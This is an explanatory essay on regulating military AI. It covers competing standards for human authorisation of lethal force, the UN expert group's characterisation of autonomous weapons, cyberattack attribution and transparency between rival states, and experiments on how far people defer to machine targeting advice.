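# Regulating military AI: human authorisation of force, attribution of cyberattacks, and transparency between rival states

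## Three proposals and the dangers they address

Military AI is software that does, or helps with, work that soldiers and analysts used to do, such as picking vehicles out of drone footage, proposing targets, steering a weapon or breaking into an enemy's computers. No global treaty deals with it specifically. Diplomats, lawyers and researchers have proposed many rules, and three of the main proposals aim to prevent unlawful killing and wars that neither side meant to start. The first would require a named person to approve a use of force before it happens. The second would set a procedure for establishing who carried out a cyberattack. The third would have rival states tell each other about their AI systems, accidents and progress.

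### An invented crisis

Ardania and Belmark are hypothetical neighbours with a disputed border. On Monday, an Ardanian drone on patrol loses its radio link, classifies a truck on the Belmark side as a missile launcher, and fires without approval from anyone in Ardania. The truck belonged to a road crew, and four people are dead. On Tuesday night, the power fails across Ardania's capital. Engineers find hostile code in the grid's control systems, which could have come from Belmark in revenge, from a criminal gang, or from a third country trying to set the two against each other. On Wednesday, Ardania's intelligence service reports that Belmark is months away from an AI system able to find and disable Ardanian air defences. Belmark's service has reported much the same about Ardania. Generals on both sides now argue that waiting is riskier than acting.

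A rule requiring human authorisation is meant to address what happened on Monday. If Ardania had built its drones to follow such a rule, the drone would have held its fire when it lost its link. An officer would have had to look at the truck, decide whether to fire, and answer for the decision, though that officer might have made the same mistake.

Tuesday's blackout poses a problem of attribution, which means establishing who carried out an operation and whether a state is legally responsible for it. An attribution protocol is an agreed procedure for investigating a cyberattack, stating how confident the investigators are, notifying the suspected state and publishing the result. It would give Ardania steps to follow before retaliating and Belmark a chance to respond.

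Transparency between the rivals addresses Wednesday's fear. If the two governments regularly exchanged information about their AI systems and had an incident channel (a standing line for telling each other about dangerous events involving AI), each could check its spies' report against what the other had told it. This would help only if each believed the other.

Adopting one of these rules does not remove the need for the others. Suppose Ardania's president personally orders an air strike on Belmark in retaliation for the blackout, and the code later turns out to be a gang's. The strike meets the authorisation rule in full because a named human authorised it, but it hits the wrong country. The president will also have less patience for a careful investigation if Belmark seems about to pull ahead.

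### How militaries use AI

Armed forces use AI for many routine tasks, such as scheduling repairs. The uses that matter here are decision support, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and nuclear warning.

A decision-support system proposes targets or actions to a person, who then decides. The US military's main example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that merges intelligence from many sources and speeds up targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Pentagon officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). One of them credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. That is about 340 targets a day, which gives a sense of the pace at which people now approve strikes. The figure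 doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target, since many teams work at once, and it comes from an official who was praising the system.

A rule that required only a human decision would not have prevented an earlier strike, because a human ordered it. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's image recognition flagged a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

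Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian investigators believe that no one was steering it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones in the attack carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas, and that the group of about six to which this one belonged sent no radio signals. Investigators found stored terrain images for navigation, and code that they said showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. They think an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place, for instance a petrol station, and the drone then picks the exact target, such as a propane tank. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia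 has inflicted with no human in the loop, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). The evidence is physical and fairly specific, but it comes entirely from one side in the war, and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from other drones in the attack.

In cyber operations, AI can find weaknesses in a target's software, write the code that exploits them and carry out the break-in. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's threat analysts say the hackers used a system called exploit_agent. According to Google, such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. Those traces should help investigators reconstruct what happened, but they help less in identifying who was behind it, since knowing that hackers speak Russian doesn't show whom they work for.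 Skill used to be a clue because only well-funded states could manage the hardest operations, but it is becoming less reliable. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic described a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing tools for break-ins. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers.

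Public evidence is thinnest on the use of AI in nuclear warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that in existing American early-warning systems, radars and satellites detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the data. The nearest current example of AI in this role is software that the Pentagon hopes to buy. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies for software to merge scattered sensor data into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. The request covers missile defence in general, not only nuclear attack. Agahi sees a benefit in using AI for this work, because software that recognises a faulty sensor could stop a false alarm. But she worries that a system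 may be good at detecting a launch and poor at judging whether it is an attack, which depends on the political situation as much as on the flight path.

### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. It contains three rules for attacks, written down in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. It still broadly accepts the three rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

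Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or civilian objects. Under proportionality, even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule on precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian.

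Ardania's drone fails on the first of these rules, since it hit a road crew, but a mistake is not always a violation. The law judges people on what they knew and could reasonably have found out. Precautions are the harder matter for Ardania. Once the radio link failed, no one could have called off the attack, and the same goes for a drone without an antenna. (It also goes for an artillery shell in flight. The shell, however, lands within a minute or so on a spot that a person chose.)

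None of the three rules states that a human must approve each strike, but Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva, comes close to deriving a demand for human judgment from them. It argues that to verify a target or weigh civilian harm, attackers must be able to foresee how their weapon will behave, and must have the time and information to judge for themselves. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, weakens that judgment. The briefing also argues that although what is "feasible" depends on circumstances, including the time available, an army that creates time pressure by using a fast system cannot use that pressure to excuse a hasty check. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a ban on some autonomous weapons and a moratorium on AI-based targeting, and a government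 lawyer might well resist its reading. But rejecting it would have the odd result that an army could loosen its legal duties by buying faster software.

AI might also help armies obey these rules. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, describe systems that watch for civilians passing through a target area, recognise the symbols on humanitarian sites and pause an attack when they detect a risk. That is a reason to regulate how armies use AI instead of banning it outright. But Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in practice.

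Before a new weapon, means or method of warfare reaches the battlefield, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires the state developing or acquiring it to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, and no outside body checks it. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policy.

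AI makes these reviews harder to do well. Human Rights Watch points out that engineers can rarely prove how a learning system will behave, so they rely on simulations and trials, which cover only some of the conditions it will meet in war. Rapid procurement is also a problem. Britain signed the contract for ASGARD, a digital targeting system, in January 2025 and had a prototype in a NATO exercise about four months later. It is also debatable whether Article 36 covers software like Maven, which influences the choice of targets but does not fire weapons itself.

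### Three legal forms

IHL has few rules on how to avoid a war. The UN Charter forbids states to attack one another, but it has no procedure for handling a blackout of unknown origin. New rules on such matters could take several forms, some more binding than others.

A treaty legally binds the states that join it. A state that breaks it is legally responsible, and the injured state can demand that it stop and make amends. But enforcement is often weak, and states that dislike a treaty can stay out. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under an existing treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a single objection can block a decision.

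A political declaration is a public promise without legal force, such as the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023. A government that ignores its promise loses some credibility but breaks no law. States can agree on declarations faster than on treaties, partly because declarations are not legally binding. Human Rights Watch complains that declarations on military AI go no further than "responsibility", and that such vague wording can obscure states' existing legal duties.

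A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that lowers the risk that one state will misread another, without limiting weapons. The classic example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which was a teleprinter link. Another is advance notice of missile tests. The term describes a step's purpose more than its legal status, so states can write such a measure into a treaty or simply start doing it.

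Regulation of military AI is mostly non-binding. Mishra and colleagues find no global agreement, only overlapping frameworks without legal force. Some of those they list, such as the G20's AI principles, concern AI in general. A framework for civilian developers gives an air force very little guidance, so this is a weaker starting point than it may seem.

### The security dilemma

Even governments that want peace may find such rules hard to accept. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a trap that arises because no state can be sure of another's intentions. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot tell whether the new weapons are for defence, so it assumes the worst and arms as well. The first state then takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up less safe, even if neither wanted a fight.

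Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the trap is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive weapons look just like offensive ones. AI fits the second condition well. Software that helps Ardania's engineers find and repair flaws in their own power grid could also find flaws in Belmark's. Satellites, which can count missile silos, cannot show what a program can do. The first condition is less clearly met, because AI also helps defenders.

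There are signs of such a race. Mishra and colleagues cite an estimate that world military spending on AI rose from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, and they quote the leaders of Russia, China and the United States on the need to lead or be self-reliant in the technology. They also fear that heavy reliance on AI in decisions could cause unintended clashes and leave diplomats too little time to stop them.

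The dilemma affects all three proposals. A state that insists on human approval may fear that its rival will skip this step and shoot first. One that helps investigate a cyberattack may have to reveal how it spies, and one that describes its AI progress may confirm that it is behind, or far enough ahead to be worth stopping. Assessing each proposal therefore means asking what exactly the rule would require, whether it would prevent the harm if states followed it, and whether rivals would accept it. For human authorisation, even what the rule would require is disputed. If the Ukrainian investigators are right about Zaporizhzhia, a person chose the petrol station and a machine chose what to hit there, so it is not obvious whether anyone authorised the strike.

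## What counts as human authorisation

Whether anyone authorised the Zaporizhzhia strike depends on which standard is used, and governments, campaigners and philosophers have proposed several. Some are based on whether a person approved the particular target. Others are based on how the weapon works, or on whether someone could foresee and direct what it would do.

### The competing standards

The most literal standard requires a named person to approve force against each target before the weapon attacks it. An inspector could check from records whether someone approved each target, but the records might not show how much that person knew, and the approval might be a week old by the time of the attack.

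Soldiers and journalists more often speak of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only what a person has selected. A weapon with a human on the loop selects and attacks targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. A weapon with a human out of the loop selects and attacks targets unsupervised. These labels don't specify how much control the person has, so a supervisor with two seconds to intervene is on the loop just as much as one with ten minutes.

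The US Department of Defense uses similar categories in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines autonomous weapon systems as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, including weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Semi-autonomous systems engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. "Fire and forget" missiles can count as semi-autonomous because a person picks the target, even though the missiles steer themselves.

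Contrary to a number of news reports, the Directive bans neither kind (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Exercising judgment means deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with due care and within the law, and does not require manual control. A commander who launches a self-targeting weapon over empty desert may have exercised all the judgment required. Since the Directive sets no minimum level, it is hard to say what would fall short of the requirement.

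"Meaningful human control" is a more demanding standard in one way and a less demanding one in another. It requires a person to understand a weapon's effects and be able to direct them, not merely press a button. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase from 2013. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, defines it more exactly, with two conditions.

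One of their conditions, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons. For example, if a commander would not want to hit a truck carrying a road crew, a weapon that tracks this reason behaves differently when the truck is carrying one. Their other condition, tracing, links the outcome to a person. At least one human involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

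Neither condition requires anyone to approve a strike or even watch it. A weapon that reliably held its fire near civilians could meet both with no human in the loop, while a tired soldier approving targets from a program he doesn't understand could fail both. This is a strength if the aim is to prevent wrongful deaths, but it makes compliance hard for others to check, because tracking comes in degrees and there is no agreed way to measure it.

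The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts possible rules on autonomous weapons under the CCW. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the measures it listed, a responsible chain of command must operate the weapon, with a human assessing the legal obligations. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system must not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and there must be a way to deactivate it or have it disable itself.

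Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered at the GGE's last session on 1 September 2026, suggests that much of this list was still in paragraph 36 of the draft report discussed there. The organisation urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Three days later, shortly before the group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate referred to the text's wording as "control and human judgment", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. In that order, "human" need only qualify "judgment", so a government could argue that software may supply the control. Türkiye also said for the record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

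### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes the weapons all this applies to. The GGE's chair called it a working characterisation, and subparagraph (c) allows for later changes. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, judges the wording a mixed success in his EJIL: Talk! blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

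The paragraph begins with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which Sari reads as covering only parts that a weapon needs to work. On that reading, a missile's launcher would count, but the army's weather station would not, because a battery can fire without its data. "Operating together" is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it, and whichever weapon is nearest may fire. Sari objects that what counts as the weapon system then changes with circumstances, and lawyers cannot always determine it in advance. The chair maintained that the new words mean the same as the old and merely avoid a term that delegations understood in different ways.

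Next, the combination must be "capable of" what follows. The chair recorded, in the session that Türkiye addressed, that these words govern the rest of the sentence and that neither the purpose of a design nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but did not adopt them. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the rules by describing a self-targeting drone as a surveillance aircraft. Sari worries that, read literally, "capable of" could bring in individual sensors and programs because they could contribute to targeting. States might then have to put things that are not weapons through an Article 36 weapons review. The wording partly addresses this concern, because it requires the combination to be capable, not each part. But it offers less reassurance if combinations can form at any moment.

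The capability in question is "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and the "and" means that a system must be able to do all three. The GGE dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. In *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an article written shortly before the final session, Sari argued for removing it again. Armies identify and select targets in stages. Under NATO's procedures, political guidance first settles which kinds of target may be attacked. Analysts then find and describe candidates, others check the intelligence and the legality, and someone confirms just before the attack that the object is the right target. People do some of this even for the most autonomous weapon, for instance by writing the description of the target it searches for. With a long list of verbs, a government can therefore point to a small human contribution to one of them and declare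 its weapon exempt.

The attack must also be of a kind that "results in loss of life". South Korea had pressed for explicit mention of lethal force, while Panama objected that "lethal" has no basis in IHL, which also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage. Because the weapon need only be "capable of" such an attack, one that could kill is covered even when its operator uses it to destroy an unoccupied radar station.

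Finally, all this happens "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The text leaves unclear whether a supervisor who could have stopped the attack, but didn't, has intervened. The natural reading is that they haven't, so the characterisation would cover supervised weapons, as Directive 3000.09 does.

Subparagraph (a) narrows the scope. Under its first sentence, a system still counts if people have determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Its second sentence excludes attacks on a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have determined. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records a long argument over the order of those words. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", because a "specific group" might be a category within which the machine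 picks individuals. The chair kept the original order but ruled out that reading, explaining that a particular formation the attackers have themselves identified is a specific group, but a class of objects from which the system chooses is not. This explanation is in the meeting record but not in the paragraph.

This exclusion depends on what people did in each case, which is hard to reconcile with the chair's insistence on capability. The United States has long classified weapons by use. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), it gave the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous when the operator fires it at an identified tank, but autonomous when the operator sends it to circle over an area and attack whatever tanks it finds.

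The drone attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia shows how much room for dispute paragraph 25 leaves. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, the drone chose from a class of objects, so the paragraph covers it on the chair's reading. Russia could reply that the station was the specific target and the propane tank only the point of aim, because the known wording doesn't distinguish a target from part of one.

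### What a sign-off rule has to fix

A usable rule must state what a human approval has to specify. For example, an Ardanian major might authorise a weapon to attack active air-defence radars inside a marked area ten kilometres square, until two in the afternoon, with at most two strikes. Her authorisation would assume that no civilian radar operates there and that she can recall the weapon until it dives. A rule that only required her to "approve" the attack would leave these terms open.

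A requirement for human authorisation specifies who must approve the use of force. Sari (2026) notes in a working paper that Directive 3000.09 defines an operator only as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, so calling the approver an operator guarantees neither rank nor legal knowledge. The GGE's drafts refer to a responsible chain of command, "including ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". This could mean that a human must answer for the assessment, even if a machine carries out parts of it, or that a human must do all of it. Sari thinks only the first reading can work.

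A person may approve a single target, a type of target, an area or a whole mission. Approving a type means, in practice, approving a "target profile", the set of conditions under which a system applies force (Moyes, 2019, *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*). An officer may intend to approve attacks on radars, but the weapon responds to a signal. Lawyers disagree about whether approving a type of target is specific enough. International humanitarian law forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) reports that some read "specific military objective" as allowing a class of targets while others do not.

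Sari splits the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the particular object fits that classification. People can finish all four before launch if a person selects the target, but if the weapon selects it, the last task has to wait until the weapon has detected something. People can know in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but not that the object the sensor later detects is a launcher rather than, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

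The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disagrees. As Sari describes it, the ICRC holds that humans must make the legal judgments and that the attack begins at activation, so the user must be satisfied then that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful. Sari answers that at activation there is nothing yet to classify, and that on the ICRC's own principles someone must keep checking information during an attack, which only the machine can do after launch. Applied consistently, the ICRC's position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC doesn't maintain.

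Sari's argument applies strongly to a weapon that roams widely, but less so to the major's order. If the major has good evidence that every radar in the area is military, she has in effect classified them all beforehand, although she still cannot know who will be standing next to one. The ICRC hopes tight limits will make such advance judgments possible. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends restricting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which is temporarily a lawful target but may be an ordinary bus again when the weapon arrives. Earlier GGE drafts contained this restriction, but the draft that went to the final session did not.

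The duration of an approval matters for the same reason. Ireland told the GGE that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. A radar that stood alone at 9 a.m. may have an ambulance parked beside it by 2 p.m. A time limit is a crude remedy, because conditions change faster on a city street than on the open sea, but an inspector can check it in a written order.

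Rules on what the approver must know are harder to write. The December 2025 draft would have had states ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects "are understood". According to the United Nations transcript of the final session, the chair weakened this wording because understanding is difficult to ensure, and said the text should instead ensure that "it can be understood". An army could meet the weaker duty by supplying a good manual, even if nobody had read it.

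The last variable is whether the person can withdraw approval. Under the December draft, states should ensure that weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" have a mechanism that destroys or disables them, so a drone that cannot receive a recall order would comply if it had a self-destruct timer. Directive 3000.09 is stricter here, because a system must break off or seek further input from its operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. Recall depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam, so a rule must also specify what the weapon does when the link fails.

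### Five test cases

The standards lead to different results when applied to particular weapons. In each case below, small changes to the facts would change the result.

- **A ship's missile defence.** Expecting an attack, an officer switches the ship's guns to automatic. They detect, track and fire at incoming missiles within seconds, and the officer can switch them off.
- **A loitering munition.** An operator launches a weapon into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, looks for enemy radars and dives on one.
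- **A lost link.** A drone operator picks out an armoured vehicle and orders an attack. Jamming cuts the link five seconds before impact, and the drone's software keeps it on the same vehicle.
- **A bulk list.** Software proposes 200 buildings as targets. A commander approves the list with one signature, and aircrews bomb the buildings over the following week.
- **A shifting network.** A satellite finds one target, a program ranks it and a rocket battery fires. An hour later a drone finds the next, a different program ranks it and a howitzer fires.

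| Case | Person approves each engagement? | Place in the loop | Directive 3000.09 | Meaningful human control? | GGE report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence | No | On | Autonomous, supervised | Probably | Covered if it could kill; limits easy to meet |
| Loitering munition | No | Out, or on if someone can recall it | Autonomous | Depends on area, time and surroundings | Covered; limits do most of the work |
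| Lost link | Yes | In, until the link fails | Semi-autonomous | Probably, for a gap of seconds | Probably not covered |
| Bulk list | On paper | In | Software not covered | Doubtful | Software not covered |
| Shifting network | Only if someone approves every strike | Varies by strike | Hard to classify | Hard to trace | Covered if no operator intervenes; boundaries unclear |

The ship fails the most literal standard, since an officer who had to approve each shot might be too late to save the crew. It does well on most of the others because the officer decides when to switch the guns on, the target profile is narrow (small, fast and heading for the ship), and few civilians are around on the open sea. Near a busy airport, the same guns would track the officer's reasons much less well. Paragraph 25 probably covers the guns even though a missile has no one aboard, because guns that can hit a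 missile can generally hit a crewed aircraft too.

Sari's example of a loitering munition is the Israeli Harpy, which compares radar emissions with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and aborts if the radar goes silent. One version can stay in the air for up to nine hours. A radar signal is fairly good evidence of a military target, but it doesn't show whether civilians are nearby, which matters for proportionality. Sari considers three remedies. The weapon could hand the decision back to a person, but this would sacrifice the speed that armies bought it for. It could assess proportionality itself, which is widely thought to be beyond current systems. Or it could break off whenever civilians or their property might be at risk, which is technically the easiest option but would often make the weapon useless. The major's order is a fourth, partial remedy, because choosing the area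 carefully makes it less likely that civilians will be at risk.

In the lost-link case a person chose the vehicle, and the gap between that choice and the strike resembles the flight of a shell. Under the Directive this is semi-autonomous, and subparagraph (a) seems to exclude it from paragraph 25. The result is reversed if the drone loses sight of the vehicle and locks on to another, because it has then selected a target, much as Ardania's drone did. A lawyer who read the chair's words about capability strictly might say that paragraph 25 covers a drone able to switch targets from the start, even if it never does. The safest design would lock on to one object and break off if it lost that object.

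The bulk list is the strongest case on paper, because a named human approved every building and the strikes therefore fully meet the most literal standard. In substance it is arguably the weakest. A commander who gave the list an hour would have 18 seconds per building, and automation bias would tempt anyone to trust the software. By the end of the week, some of the information would be seven days old. Tracing fails if the commander doesn't understand how the program chose the buildings, and tracking fails if the aircrews cannot act on changes. Rules on autonomous weapons would not help, because SIPRI finds that the characterisation in an earlier GGE draft left out decision-support systems, and the new wording does not clearly include them when a person makes the final choice.

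Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call "human in the loop" too weak a safeguard for this sort of case. They propose that staff should be able to reject the software's output without disrupting their work and see which model and data produced it. Doubtful cases should go automatically to senior people, and no output should trigger force by itself. The proposal is conceptual and they have not tested it, but it shows what is missing from the bulk list, which guarantees only the ban on automatic force.

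Any standard that assumes a fixed weapon with a fixed operator is hard to apply to the shifting network. A satellite analyst, two programmers, a network manager and a gun crew may each have contributed to a strike without any of them understanding the whole. The phrase "operating together" lets lawyers treat each temporary chain as a weapon system, but it gives no basis for choosing which chains to review before a war, when there may be thousands of possible combinations. A sign-off rule could avoid part of this problem by requiring one named officer to approve each target, whatever equipment was involved. The network would record which sensor, program and weapon it had used.

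## Whether a human sign-off amounts to control

A named officer who approves every target controls the strikes only if she would reject a bad one. If she would approve anything the software proposed, her approval does not change who is killed. Psychologists have tested how often people catch a machine's mistakes, mostly with volunteers and simulated targets. The wars in Gaza and Iran are more directly relevant, but much less is known about what the reviewers there did.

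### How mistakes get through a review

In a hypothetical case, software proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 30% of the wrong targets and 5% of the right ones. On average she approves 7 wrong targets and 85.5 right ones, so 7 of the 92.5 approved targets (7.6%) are still wrong.

More generally, let *w* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of right proposals that she rejects. The share of approved targets that are wrong is then

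*w*(1 − *r*) / [*w*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)].

With *w* fixed at 10%, different reviewers produce these results:

| Wrong targets rejected | Right targets rejected | Wrong targets approved | All targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 10% | 5% | 9 | 94.5 | 9.5% |
| 30% | 5% | 7 | 92.5 | 7.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 7 | 70 | 10.0% |
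| 80% | 5% | 2 | 87.5 | 2.3% |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 56 | 3.6% |

A high number of rejections is poor evidence of control, even though it makes a reviewer look strict. A reviewer who rejects 30% of valid targets and 30% of mistaken ones turns down 30 targets in every 100, but she cannot tell them apart. Her approved list is shorter, so fewer mistaken strikes follow, but the proportion of mistaken targets is the same as on the list she received.

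Whoever sets the software's confidence threshold for proposing a target may matter more than the reviewer. Suppose a commander lowers that threshold, so that 20 of every 100 proposals are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of the wrong proposals and rejects 5% of the correct ones would approve 90 targets, of which 14 (15.6%) would be wrong. To return to the earlier rate of 7.6%, she would have to catch about 69% of the wrong proposals.

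A human sign-off provides less control when the reviewer has less time. If 10% of proposed targets are wrong, a reviewer might catch 80% of those with a ten-minute check but only 10% with a 20-second glance, while rejecting 5% of right targets in both cases. In an eight-hour shift, the reviewer could make 48 careful checks and approve about 42 targets, one of them wrong, or take 1,440 glances and approve about 1,360, of which 130 would be wrong. Switching from checks to glances would therefore raise approvals 32-fold and mistaken approvals 135-fold, but a commander who sees only the number of approved targets would probably consider it an improvement.

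### Experiments on following a machine's advice

None of these rejection rates comes from data. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a related experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. An adviser then gave an opinion, and they could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether they called the adviser an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. Some rounds had no advice.

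Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. In the statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that slight knowledge of AI leads to overconfidence in it. The differences are modest, however, and switching is not in itself a mistake, because good advice should change a wrong answer. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to take advice.

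A follow-up with future officers comes closer to measuring excessive trust. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants, members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The comparison covered only easier rounds, in which anyone could find the right answer by checking the picture against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the other group. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for practice scores and background in AI.

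This is encouraging for armies, but it is one small study. The cadets' result rests on 20 errors. The cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did, by which time AI chatbots had become common. They were also better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% right when practising against the public's 52%, although the gap in trust remained after adjustment. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

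They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably inflated, because the number of rounds analysed is about what one would expect if it included rounds in which the participant had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. If so, the figures for wrong advice also understate how often people gave up a correct answer.

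Distrust of machines can lead to deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under extreme stress.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found far more deference than the aircraft experiments did. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked as containing enemies and half civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants had to recall whether it contained enemies or civilians, hear a robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, but not that its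 opinions were random.

In the first experiment, with 135 people from a university, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy was 72.1% before they heard from the robot and fell to 53.8% when it disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, participants reversed their identification in 67.3% of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. That is worse than guessing, because participants were usually right at first, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed. Decisions about firing changed about as often as identifications did.

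The robot's appearance made little difference to how often people deferred to it. They deferred to a lifelike humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements, and to a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box in 65.1%. People will probably defer about as often to targeting software, which has no face.

One likely reason these participants gave way so much more often than the cadets is that they had nothing to check. The mark had vanished, and they were only about 55% confident in their memory of it, whereas the cadets could look at the wings and tail again. A reviewer who sees only a map pin and a score is more like Holbrook's participants than the cadets.

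People may also be misled by a wrong recommendation when they can see the evidence themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

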